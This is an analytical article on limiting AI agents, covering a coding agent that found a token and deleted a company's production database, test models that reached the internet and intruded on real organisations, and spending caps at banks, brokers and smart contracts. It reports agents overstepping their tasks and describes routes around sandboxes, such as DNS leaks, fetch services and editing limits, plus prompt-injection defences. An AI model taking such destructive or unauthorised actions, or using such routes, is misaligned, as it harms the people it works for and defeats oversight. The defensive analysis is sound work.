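Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known. He says Railway gave him no warning when he created it. He also claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control.

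Abdelwahab disputes this. He lists the same four kinds of token as Railway's documentation and says a suitable one existed, but that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway (2026) had already described this kind of risk when it introduced its OAuth login in January, noting that people who created tokens by hand for other companies' tools had to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

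Both accounts are partly right. A project token for the staging environment would not have reached the production volume, so Crane is wrong that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment. But the account, workspace and project tokens described in Railway's documentation differ in which resources they reach, and none is limited to changing domains. A token for managing production domains would still have needed access to production.

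A short expiry could also have helped. If the token had lasted an hour, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it.

### The backups and the recovery

Railway stored its volume backups on the same volume as the data. Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and says Railway had buried it. The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

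The rental companies had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer PocketOS customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

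Railway recovered the data. Crane posted on April 27 that Railway's chief executive had told him so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer was running again "with all their data".

His explanation of the backups differs from Crane's. He says the deletion also affected the backup records, which made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another location, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. If the offsite copies were available throughout, PocketOS's data was safer than Crane could have known on Saturday, but a copy the customer can't see or restore is of little use while the business is down.

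Customers still have reason to keep their own copies. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, repeats the warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It advises customers to export their data to separate storage and says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. It doesn't advise them to rely on the disaster backups.

### Who was to blame, and what Railway changed

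Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He points out that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop operations from altering or destroying production environments, and he thinks these protections and the agent's rules failed together. But he considers Railway's failures arguably worse, because they came from the design of its system and affected every customer with production data there.

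Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). That fairly describes his intent, but a token gives access to whoever can read it. The agent could read the file containing the token, so it had the token's powers from the start of the task.

Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's token screen was misleading and that its deletion process had a gap. He also says the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

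The gap was that Railway's grace period for deleted volumes did not cover deletions through the API, the interface for programs, which still took effect immediately. Railway (2025) had introduced the grace period in August 2025 for deletions from the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. It gave customers 48 hours to restore the data with one click. Railway's documentation still presents the API as the normal way to automate work on its platform, although Abdelwahab calls the route the agent used a "legacy endpoint", which suggests it is obsolete.

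After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced on May 1 in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of the backups and said it would reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens.

The delay applies to every request, whichever key it carries, so it is a limit at the venue rather than on the token. It should prevent another immediate, apparently permanent loss. Abdelwahab goes further, saying the issue "can't happen moving forward". But an account token can still do anything its owner is allowed to do, including deleting a production volume. An agent could still take a company's database out of service, though the company would have 48 hours to notice and reverse the deletion.

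Railway also has a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it had two policies, both about making services reachable from the public internet, and neither prevented anyone from deleting a database.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would work better, provided the agent can't read the messages.

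Railway now steers agents towards its remote MCP server. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects to share, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This design would have left no long-lived token in a file. Abdelwahab says the fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that claim is too strong. Although the tools limit which operations an agent can perform, it can still perform a permitted operation on the wrong project if the user has shared that project.

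Railway's guide for AI agents gives different advice to agents on a user's own computer, telling them to use Railway's command-line program. Logging in to that program stores a session on the computer, which may be convenient but leaves another credential where a coding agent could find it.

### Sandboxes and outbound network rules

A sandbox limits what an agent can read and which systems it can contact. For example, the operating system can make only one project folder visible to the agent's program. If the file containing Crane's token was outside that folder, the agent would not have found it.

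Outbound network rules govern the connections a program makes to other computers. When the agent tries to open a web page, its program looks up the site's numerical address and requests a connection to it. A firewall or network proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination against a list. Under a default-deny rule, it blocks every destination that isn't on the list.

Network rules can stop a request even when it carries a valid key. They also matter when the agent has no key, because an agent skilled at finding software flaws may be able to break into a system without one. Restricting the company's own tokens doesn't protect another organisation whose server has such a flaw, but blocking the agent from connecting to that server prevents it from exploiting the flaw over the network.

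Network rules also have limits, because a rule usually names a destination, and one destination may offer both harmless and harmful operations. Railway uses the same API address for staging and production, so a rule that let PocketOS's agent manage staging through the API would also have let the deletion request through. PocketOS could have blocked Railway's API completely if the agent didn't need it. Otherwise, it had to rely on the token to separate staging from production.

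The purchasing agent has a similar problem. It needs to contact the bank's proxy, and a network rule can't distinguish a $180 payment from a $2,000 payment to the same place. It also needs to compare suppliers. A short list of approved supplier sites would keep it away from most hostile pages but might prevent it from finding the cheapest toner.

If the agent can reach an online service that fetches web pages on request, it can use that service to read sites that the firewall blocks. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but permits unrestricted domain name lookups can also leak information. The agent could put a secret in the name it looks up, and the lookup would carry the secret to whoever runs the server that answers for that name.

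Complete isolation avoids these problems for agents that don't need outside connections, such as one that solves test problems using files already in the sandbox. But someone still has to check that the connection is closed.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's production systems during a test, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been offline. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

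Anthropic found three incidents, all involving the evaluation environment of Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. In each, a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's production systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release generally. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

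The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access.

This statement was only text in a prompt, and it was false. It may have made the consequences worse, because a model that has been told every system it meets is part of an exercise has less reason to avoid attacking one. Crane had made a similar mistake with his token. He thought of it as a key for managing domains because he had created it for that, but his purpose had no effect on what Railway would accept.

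Tarre reports that the three incidents occurred across six runs. Six out of 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. Three organisations suffered intrusions, even though that rate would be very low for many kinds of software error. The figure also assumes that the review found every case, and it reflects a mix of models and tasks that may differ from those in the next set of tests.

A closed connection would have kept the models away from all three organisations regardless of how they behaved. Anthropic and Irregular needed to agree on who would close it, and one of them needed to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the tests began.

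## Venues: limits applied where the action takes effect

Railway's 48-hour delay applies to the stored data, so it protects a database whichever token the deletion request carries. A bank can similarly protect the purchasing agent's money by putting the $500 daily limit on the account. The bank then declines any payment that would take the day's total above $500, even if the agent has ignored its prompt, bypassed the policy service and found a second key.

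Venue limits can firmly cap an agent's spending, but a venue can only limit what it measures, which may not be what the customer wants to limit. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, introduced these limits for AI agents in November 2026. They restrict how much an agent can trade, but a customer can still lose more than the settings seem to allow.

### One total for every key

The agent's program records the payments it makes, and a policy service records the requests it receives. The bank must record every payment from the account to calculate the balance, so the total it compares with the $500 limit includes payments from every session, agent and key.

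Payments made by people also count toward the account's daily limit. If the finance director pays a $400 bill from the account in the morning, the agent has only $100 left for the day. The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account, which also prevents the agent from spending the rest of the company's money.

The bank applies the limit to the final amount when it makes the payment. It can't mistake 450 pounds for $450, as a policy service might, because it must convert the pounds to dollars before deducting them from the account. It still has to check the total against the limit and deduct the payment in one step, or two simultaneous payments could both pass even though together they exceed the limit.

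The bank's limit doesn't cover money held elsewhere. If the agent can also use a company credit card with its own $500 daily limit, it can spend $1,000 a day. With access to m venues whose daily limits are L₁ to Lₘ, the most it can spend in a day is

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ.

For a venue with no limit, the figure to add is the whole balance plus any credit.

### Who can change the limit

A venue limit reliably constrains an agent only if the agent can't use its access to change the limit. The agent also mustn't be able to give itself that power, for example by resetting the password of someone who has it.

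On GitHub, a site where many companies store their code, a company can protect a branch, which is a line of development such as the main version of its product. By default, GitHub then refuses to delete the branch or to accept a "force push", which would replace its history. The company can also require a second person to approve changes before they enter the branch. GitHub runs these checks on its own servers, so a coding agent can't avoid them by choosing a different command or editing a file on its own computer. The same limits are optional for an agent whose account has permission to bypass them.

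Administrators, however, can bypass the approval requirement unless the company extends it to them, and they can edit or remove the rules. If a developer with administrator rights lets an agent use their login, the agent has those rights too. It would be safer to give the agent its own account that can propose changes but can't alter the settings. Even then, the agent can damage any branch the company hasn't protected.

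The power to change a limit sometimes depends on a seemingly unrelated system. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets customers restrict where a wallet can send money, and it confirms each new rule with a one-time code sent by email. This works well against an agent that can use only the wallet, but an agent that also sorts its owner's email could read the code and confirm a rule itself.

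### Coinbase's Agent Controls

Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, lets customers connect a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to their accounts to do research and place trades. At launch, customers could connect an agent to their main account, and Coinbase had not yet released the promised limits on trade size and spending. Its comparison to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account" therefore overstated how restricted the agent's access was.

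Those limits launched on November 11 as Agent Controls. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes three that customers can use now and a fourth that is coming.

| Control | What Coinbase refuses | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum trade size | Any single order above the limit | Many smaller orders |
| 24-hour volume limit | An order that would take the last 24 hours' total above the limit | The same amount of trading the next day |
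| Auto-stop | New trades once the portfolio has lost more than a set percentage | Further losses on what the portfolio holds |
| Product permissions (not yet available) | Trades in categories the customer has turned off | Losses in the other categories |

In its short summary of the launch, Coinbase tells customers they can "choose which products your agents trade", but it had not yet released that control.

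Coinbase checks the limits on its own servers. Customers change them in the app or on the website, after logging in with a password and a second form of identification. The agent can read its limits with a tool, but Coinbase says neither the prompt nor the agent can change them.

This is the right arrangement, and it meets the condition if the agent can reach Coinbase only through the tools provided. But an agent that operates the customer's own browser, with the customer already logged in, might be able to open the settings page and raise the limit unless Coinbase asks for a new verification code first. A customer who wants a firm limit should not give the agent access to that browser session.

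Coinbase also leaves orders uncapped if the customer sets no limits, so a customer's agent may trade without any even though the product can enforce them.

### What a volume limit measures

The 24-hour limit covers a rolling period, so an agent can't double its spending by trading just before and just after midnight. If it spends $500 at 11:55 p.m., that amount counts until 11:55 p.m. the next day. The agent can still spend $500 every day and would need 40 days to spend $20,000.

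A volume limit caps how much an agent trades, not how much the customer can lose. A customer who holds $2,000 of ether, a cryptocurrency, and sets a $500 volume limit would still lose $600 if the price fell by 30%, even if the agent placed no orders. If the agent instead bought $50 of ether ten times, selling it after each purchase, the purchases alone would use up the limit, although the agent never had more than $50 at risk at one time.

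For ordinary purchases of crypto or shares, the most a customer can lose on a day's purchases is roughly the day's limit, because anything the agent buys can at worst become worthless. The cap is approximate because Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees. If the agent orders 0.2 ether when the price is $2,500, the order counts as $500. If the price rises to $2,550 before the trade goes through, the customer pays $510. An order that states the dollars to spend instead of the quantity to buy avoids this, but the agent chooses which kind to place.

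If a limit applies and Coinbase can't work out what an order is worth, it refuses the order, so the limit fails closed.

The limits never block an agent from cancelling an order or closing a position, and they don't apply to exit orders attached to a trade, which sell automatically when the price reaches a chosen level. These exemptions are sensible, since a customer with a falling investment needs a way out of it. But an agent with a $100 trade limit can still close a much larger position at a bad moment.

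### What auto-stop leaves running

Auto-stop comes closest to a loss limit because the customer sets it as a percentage loss. With a 5% threshold on a $2,000 portfolio, it takes effect when the portfolio is worth less than

$2,000 × (1 − 0.05) = $1,900.

PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent "stops placing trades until you turn trading back on in the Coinbase app". Stopping new trades doesn't sell what the portfolio already holds, so it does less than some customers might expect.

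The loss after auto-stop triggers depends on what the agent bought before it. If the remaining $1,900 is all in ether and the price falls another 30%, the portfolio is worth $1,330. The customer has lost $670, about a third of the original $2,000, even though auto-stop worked as described. If $1,000 of the portfolio were in cash, only the other $900 could still lose value.

A portfolio can also drop straight past the threshold. If it is worth $1,950 at Friday's close and $1,700 at Monday's open, auto-stop would take effect only after a 15% loss.

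The stop might even make a loss worse. Read literally, "stops placing trades" includes sales, so an agent that would have sold its ether at $1,890 may have to keep it. Coinbase states an exemption for closing positions under its trade-size and volume limits. Its documentation describes those two limits in detail but doesn't mention auto-stop, so the exemption may not apply there.

An attached stop-loss order limits the loss on a particular investment better than auto-stop does, because it triggers a sale when the price falls to a chosen level. The loss can still be larger than planned, since buyers may be offering less than that price when the order triggers. Customers who rely on these orders should check that they stay active after auto-stop halts the agent.

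Auto-stop limits how many more decisions a losing agent can make, which is useful if the agent has misunderstood its instructions or keeps buying as prices fall. Its usefulness depends partly on how Coinbase measures the percentage. If the measurement restarts each time the customer turns trading back on, ten 5% losses in a row would leave about $1,197 of the original $2,000.

Futures make this harder to control. A futures contract exposes a trader to gains and losses on an asset worth more than the trader's deposit. If a $2,000 deposit supports a $6,000 position, a 10% fall in the asset's price costs the trader $600, or 30% of the deposit.

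### Separate portfolios and small payments

The firmest limit Coinbase offers is a separate portfolio. A customer can put in only what they are willing to lose and restrict the agent to that portfolio. If the customer puts in $2,000 and the agent can't borrow or get more money, the customer can't lose more than $2,000.

Coinbase doesn't count transfers between a customer's portfolios toward the spending limits, so an agent with access to two portfolios and permission to move money between them could refill the smaller one. To keep the agent isolated, the customer has to approve only one portfolio or withhold the transfer permission. Isolation is also unavailable for some of the riskiest trades, because Coinbase offers isolated agent portfolios only for ordinary crypto trading and customers can trade US futures only in the default portfolio.

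Coinbase says that none of its agent tools can withdraw crypto or cash. This is a strong assurance for customers who connect by logging in, but it covers only the tools. Customers who use the command-line version keep a key on their computer, and a coding agent may be able to use that key without going through the tools. The key's permissions would then determine what the agent could do.

The agent can send money to outsiders only by buying data. It can pay approved data providers up to 5 USDC (about $5) at a time through x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests. Nobody can reverse these payments once they settle. Neither the approved list nor the per-payment cap limits total spending, so 100 payments could come to 500 USDC if no other control intervened. Coinbase suggests giving the agent a budget, such as 1 USDC for a piece of research, but warns that "an instruction to the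 agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit". It says additional account and spending controls may apply.

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports that models capable of writing code were poor judges of when their own work justified more spending. Ramp sells software for controlling company expenses, so it has an interest in that finding. A Coinbase wallet for agents has limits per payment and per session, which only the customer can set. An agent that starts a new session may get a new session allowance.

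Human confirmation also varies with how a customer connects. When Coinbase tested several models, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order at once. The model generates Claude's question, so it offers no more assurance than the model's other behaviour. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT* reports that, in a later product, no order goes through until the user approves it on a Coinbase confirmation card. Coinbase still applies the spending limits to approved orders, so a hasty click can't override them.

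### Robinhood's account and card

Robinhood, an American stockbroker, launched a similar service on May 27, 2026. The agent can trade only with money the customer deposits in a separate account for it. Customers get a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, according to The Paypers.

When Robinhood's agentic trading service started, agents could only buy and sell shares. An agent that buys shares with the account's own cash can't lose more than the account holds, so the deposit capped the possible loss. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns of "the possible loss of your entire investment", which is consistent with that cap. The account limits how much the agent can lose but doesn't make a loss less likely.

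Finder, a site that compares financial products, reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto. An option gives its buyer the right to trade an asset at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, but the seller may owe much more. A customer may therefore now be able to lose more than the deposit, depending on which option trades Robinhood lets an agent make.

Robinhood's notifications can't limit trades because they arrive afterward. Robinhood warns that agent trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. A customer who wants to prevent trades has to require approval first. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* explains that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation.

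Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit before the agent can use the card and can choose to approve each purchase. A Robinhood vice president told the Wall Street Journal that the agent doesn't receive the real card number.

Such a card would constrain the purchasing agent even if it got around the limits written into "pay" by filling in a supplier's checkout form with its browser tool. The request would still go to the card issuer, which would apply the same limit. But the limit applies only to that card, so if the browser has another card stored, the agent may be able to use that one instead.

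An issuer cannot tell from a card limit or an account limit whether a charge is fair. If the toner supplier charges $180 twice for one order, both payments, $360 in total, pass the $500 rule. Such mistakes may be common. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested how models handled purchases, including dishonest ones, and found that repeat charges and charges above the listed price made up 112 of 141 recorded scam events. In nine cases a seller asked for a second payment for data that the model already had. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. The paper recommends checking receipts and listed prices before paying, which the buyer's own software has to do. The cap limits the damage when that software fails.

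### A spending limit in a blockchain contract

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Some blockchains can also store programs, called smart contracts, and these can hold money. A company could put the purchasing agent's money in a contract with a rule like this:

```
pay(recipient, amount):
    require caller == agent_key
    require spent_today + amount <= 500
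    spent_today = spent_today + amount
    send amount to recipient
```

When the agent requests a payment, the computers on the network run this code. If either condition fails, they reject the whole request and no money moves. The network handles requests to the contract one after another, so two $300 payments can't both be checked against a total of zero. Another line would reset the total to zero each day.

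The agent often holds a session key, which is temporary and which the contract accepts only for certain actions. The owner keeps another key that can change the limit or cancel the agent's access. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps, approved recipients and time limits as close to the wallet as possible, so they still hold if the agent's software misbehaves.

Whoever has the key to an ordinary crypto wallet can spend everything in it. A contract that limits spending is a big improvement, provided the owner's key isn't on the agent's computer and the limits cover every way of moving money. On many blockchains, for example, an owner can "approve" another address to take tokens later. If the contract counted payments but ignored approvals, the agent could hand over the money without appearing to spend it. Circle's rules on recipients cover both payments and approvals.

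A contract can't easily apply a dollar limit to a currency whose price changes. It has a record of how many tokens it holds but needs an outside source for the price, and if that source is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. The problem is much smaller for USDC, which Circle designed to be worth a dollar.

### Lobstar Wilde

An incident in February 2026 showed what can happen without a transfer limit. An OpenAI employee had built Lobstar Wilde, a crypto trading bot with an account on X, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot had been running for less than three days when, according to Finder, it tried to send a stranger a small tip on February 22 and instead sent everything it had. By the bot's own account, that was about a quarter of a million dollars.

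"Make no mistakes" is a particularly weak instruction because it doesn't specify what to avoid. Even a better one, such as "never send more than $100", would have left the decision with the model. The bot sent its whole balance in one transfer, which its wallet allowed.

A limit in the wallet could have stopped this transfer. If the bot's money had been in a contract that refused transfers larger than a normal tip, the network would have rejected it. Finder argues that the precautions available to brokerage customers would not have helped, since the bot wasn't a customer of those platforms, and that is true of the platforms' own settings.

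The case also shows that a limit set by the agent's balance rises when the agent makes money. Lobstar Wilde's holdings had apparently grown to five times the original $50,000, so it could lose more. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* advises companies to keep an agent's balance small because it is "a hard ceiling" on the loss. This is good advice, although Fireblocks sells the wallets it describes. An owner who wants the ceiling to stay fixed also has to move the gains out regularly.

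### Stockbrokers and the Knight Capital losses

Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem before there were AI agents. Some stockbrokers used to let trading firms send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first, a practice known as "naked access". If a trading firm's software went wrong, the broker could be responsible for trades it had never examined.

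In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended the practice of brokers letting trading firms send orders to an exchange without passing through the broker's controls. A broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be errors because of their price, size or repetition. Apart from a narrow exception for certain checks by other brokers, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A trading firm can have its own checks, but the broker can't rely on them in place of its own limits.

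This is very close to the condition that an agent's guardrails must meet. The party that wants to trade must not control the limit on its trading, even if it promises to be careful.

Knight Capital showed how much the missing limits can matter. Knight, a large American broker, used an automatic system to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Before trading began on August 1, 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still had an old, unused function. The new orders activated that function, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

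According to the SEC's October 2013 order, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it then had to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million, in the agency's first case under the rule.

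Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Its main risk-monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had taken place, and staff had to notice any problem themselves. The SEC found that Knight had no link between the account where the positions built up and a firm-wide limit that would automatically block more orders.

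A limit would have reduced Knight's loss but not prevented it entirely. Knight lost about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion of unwanted purchases and sales. If an automatic control had stopped it at $100 million, the same percentage would have meant a loss of about $7 million. Like auto-stop, the control would have halted new orders but left Knight with the positions from trades it had already made.

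The rule exists mainly to protect brokers and markets, so its thresholds may be far above what one customer can afford to lose. A broker can comply with it and still let an agent lose a customer's entire $2,000. The rule applies to securities markets and doesn't cover ordinary trading in bitcoin or ether. Customers who want a limit suited to their savings need settings like Coinbase's or a separate account like Robinhood's.

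### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers, warned brokers in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (Fortune, 2026). The report, released in December 2025, also raised concerns about agents acting without human approval, making decisions that are hard to trace and revealing sensitive data. It warned that an agent trained toward a badly chosen goal could make decisions that harm investors.

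FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them, but it leaves the choice of controls to brokers. A firm could follow much of this advice without limiting any customer's loss, because tracking helps it reconstruct a bad trade but doesn't prevent one, as a pre-trade limit can.

The platforms, meanwhile, place the risk on customers. Finder compared the published terms of five of them.

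| Service | Who bears the risk | Protection described |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer, for all trades by the agent | Separately funded account |
| Public | The customer, who must check the strategy and instructions | Approval of each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The customer, who makes the final decision on trades | Trading rules set in advance |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer, for all trading activity | Separate portfolio and trading limits |
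| Webull | The customer, who must check orders and positions | No separate account for the agent |

Robinhood states in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents that customers connect. Its support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which may help in a dispute, but the company does not promise to repay losses from an agent's decisions.

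Federal investor protection, provided through the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad purchase in an account at a healthy firm.

Terms that assign losses to the customer don't cancel the broker's other duties. Whichever broker sends the order to an exchange still has to apply the limits in Rule 15c3-5. It is less clear what else a broker owes a customer when another company's agent makes the decision. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) identifies responsibility and supervision as open questions now that assistants can execute trades. The House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC similar questions in June 2026, and Finder found no public reply.

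Researchers have also proposed a protocol called ARS that would set money aside to reimburse users when an agent fails. Fortune reports that the protocol's designers expect pricing the risk to be the difficult part. For now, how much a customer can lose depends much more on the balance of the account the agent can use than on the terms. A Robinhood customer who buys shares through an agent account holding $2,000 can lose up to $2,000. A Webull customer who connects an agent to a main account holding $50,000 accepts similar terms, but without further limits the agent could lose 25 times as much.

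## One spending rule at five layers: comparing the guarantees

The company in the toner example can put its $500 rule at any of the five layers, or at several. The table compares the results, assuming the bank offers daily limits on both keys and accounts.

| Layer | What the check can see | Who can change the rule | What defeats it | Rate or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model reads, including hostile text | The developer, though other text in the prompt can override it | Prompt injection, a rule lost from a long conversation, an ordinary mistake | Rate |
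| Model wrapper | The conversation and the proposed payment | The developer, and the agent if it can edit its program's files | For a second model, a misjudgment; for a counter in code, restarts and parallel sessions; for both, another route to the money | Rate for a second model; bound per counter for code |
| Policy service | The details of the payment and the service's own records | Whoever runs the service | Payments that bypass it, wrong or missing data, two requests at once | Bound on payments sent to it |
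| Credential | The operation, the account and the spending on that key | Whoever issues the keys | A second key | Bound per key |
| Venue | Every payment from the account, but not the reason for it | The account's administrators | Money held elsewhere, or an agent with an administrator's login | Bound per account |

Going down the table, the checks cover more of the payments and have less information about each one.

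### One failure in 1,000 orders

An example with assumed figures shows how much the choice of layer matters. Suppose again that an agent restrained only by its prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a forbidden payment on each order. Over 1,000 independent orders, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, and a single failure can cost the whole $20,000.

The developer now adds a wrapper in which a second model checks each payment. If p is the chance that the prompt fails on an order, and q is the share of those failures that the wrapper misses, the chance of at least one forbidden payment in n orders is

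1 − (1 − pq)^n.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If the wrapper fails on exactly the orders where the prompt fails, q is 1 and the chance stays at 63%.

A daily cap at the bank changes neither p nor q, only how much a failure can cost.

| Controls | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 orders | Most the agent can spend in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 63% | $20,000 |
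| Prompt and wrapper, q = 0.1 | 9.5% | $20,000 |
| Prompt and wrapper, q = 0.5 | 39% | $20,000 |
| Prompt and wrapper, q = 1 | 63% | $20,000 |
| Prompt and a $500 cap at one venue | 63% | $500 |
| Prompt and separate $500 caps at four venues | 63% | $2,000 |

Suppose also that every failure costs the maximum and that the finance director switches the agent off the same evening. The average loss over 1,000 orders is the chance of a failure multiplied by the most the agent can spend in a day. That comes to about $12,600 for the prompt alone, $1,900 with the independent wrapper, $316 with the prompt and one cap, and $48 with all three. If nobody notices the failure, the losses can continue the next day.

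Bounds also rest on assumptions. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets and describes a program that reserves money before each call to a model. If the program reserves rᵢ for call i, the call actually costs cᵢ, and the budget is B, then

Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B,

provided that no call costs more than its reservation. This depends on a sound estimate of each call's cost and on the model's provider respecting the limit on the length of the answer. A purchasing agent's cap needs a similar condition. If a shop can authorise $180 and later charge $195, a limit that counts only authorisations is slightly too loose.

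### When two layers fail on the same orders

The 9.5% figure depends on multiplying miss rates, as does the usual argument for adding layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states explicitly that, if the layers fail independently, the probability of an attack getting through is the product of their miss rates.

Software engineers learned to distrust that condition long before there were AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard cases. Programs written by different language models have the same problem. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five such programs gave less than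 half of the expected gain in reliability.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that a check ought to block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one of them missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. This would correspond to q = 0.5 in the table, although the misses of a judge and a prompt may not overlap to the same degree.

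The text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge did. But together with one of these judges they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also measured what each check added to three judges already in place, totalling the results over all four possible trios. The patterns caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, and a fourth judge caught 22. Those totals count a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the totals are 31 for the patterns and 21 for a fourth judge, so the value of another judge depends partly on whether anyone reads its referrals.

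A check's accuracy when run alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to the full stack. Extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals as misses), but the full stack caught nothing new because the judges already covered those cases.

Yang acknowledges that these results don't establish that patterns and models fail independently. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from an area they weren't written for. Nobody was trying to defeat the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

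Adding a second model from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favors using a different company's model, but it also found that more accurate models share more errors. Yang found no clear benefit from mixing vendors. A DeepSeek judge overlapped with the other judges about as much as judges from a single vendor overlapped with one another.

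Security specialists compare layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Baracaldo compares a language model to a doughnut, with a hole that training can shrink but not close. Adding instructions to the prompt doesn't add a second doughnut, so she counts a model and its prompt as one layer and advises against using a model to guard itself.

The bank's cap can also fail, for example if someone types $5,000 instead of $500, but a sentence on the supplier's website can't cause that failure.

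### Two controls with the same score

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two controls that each had an attack success rate of zero in testing, including against attackers who rewrote their text after every failure. One was a prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in outside content and take high-risk actions only at the user's explicit request. The other was a gate that allowed such actions only if the platform itself had recorded a confirmation.

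With the gate in place, the model attempted the malicious action in 53.3% of the cases with rewritten attacks, and the gate blocked every attempt. With the prompt, the model attempted it in 36.7% of cases, but no attempt took effect. In the ordinary tests, the model usually left out some of the arguments such calls needed. The gate would still block every attempt by a model that followed the attacker's instructions more fully, but some attempts might succeed if only the prompt were in place.

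Yin attacked the prompt in seven rounds and didn't break it, so the claim that the prompt's zero is more fragile rests mainly on how the two controls work. Harder tests give the claim some support. In those tests, the same prompt combined with a keyword filter let through 1.9% and 6.2% of attacks, but the second figure comes from only 16 cases.

### What the cap cannot judge

The cap would let the agent spend $500 on office chairs that nobody asked for. It would also allow a $480 payment to a fraudster who had copied the toner supplier's invoice and changed the account number. If the air conditioning in the server room failed and the repair cost $700, the bank would decline the payment. In each case the cap would work as the company wrote it but produce a result the company didn't want.

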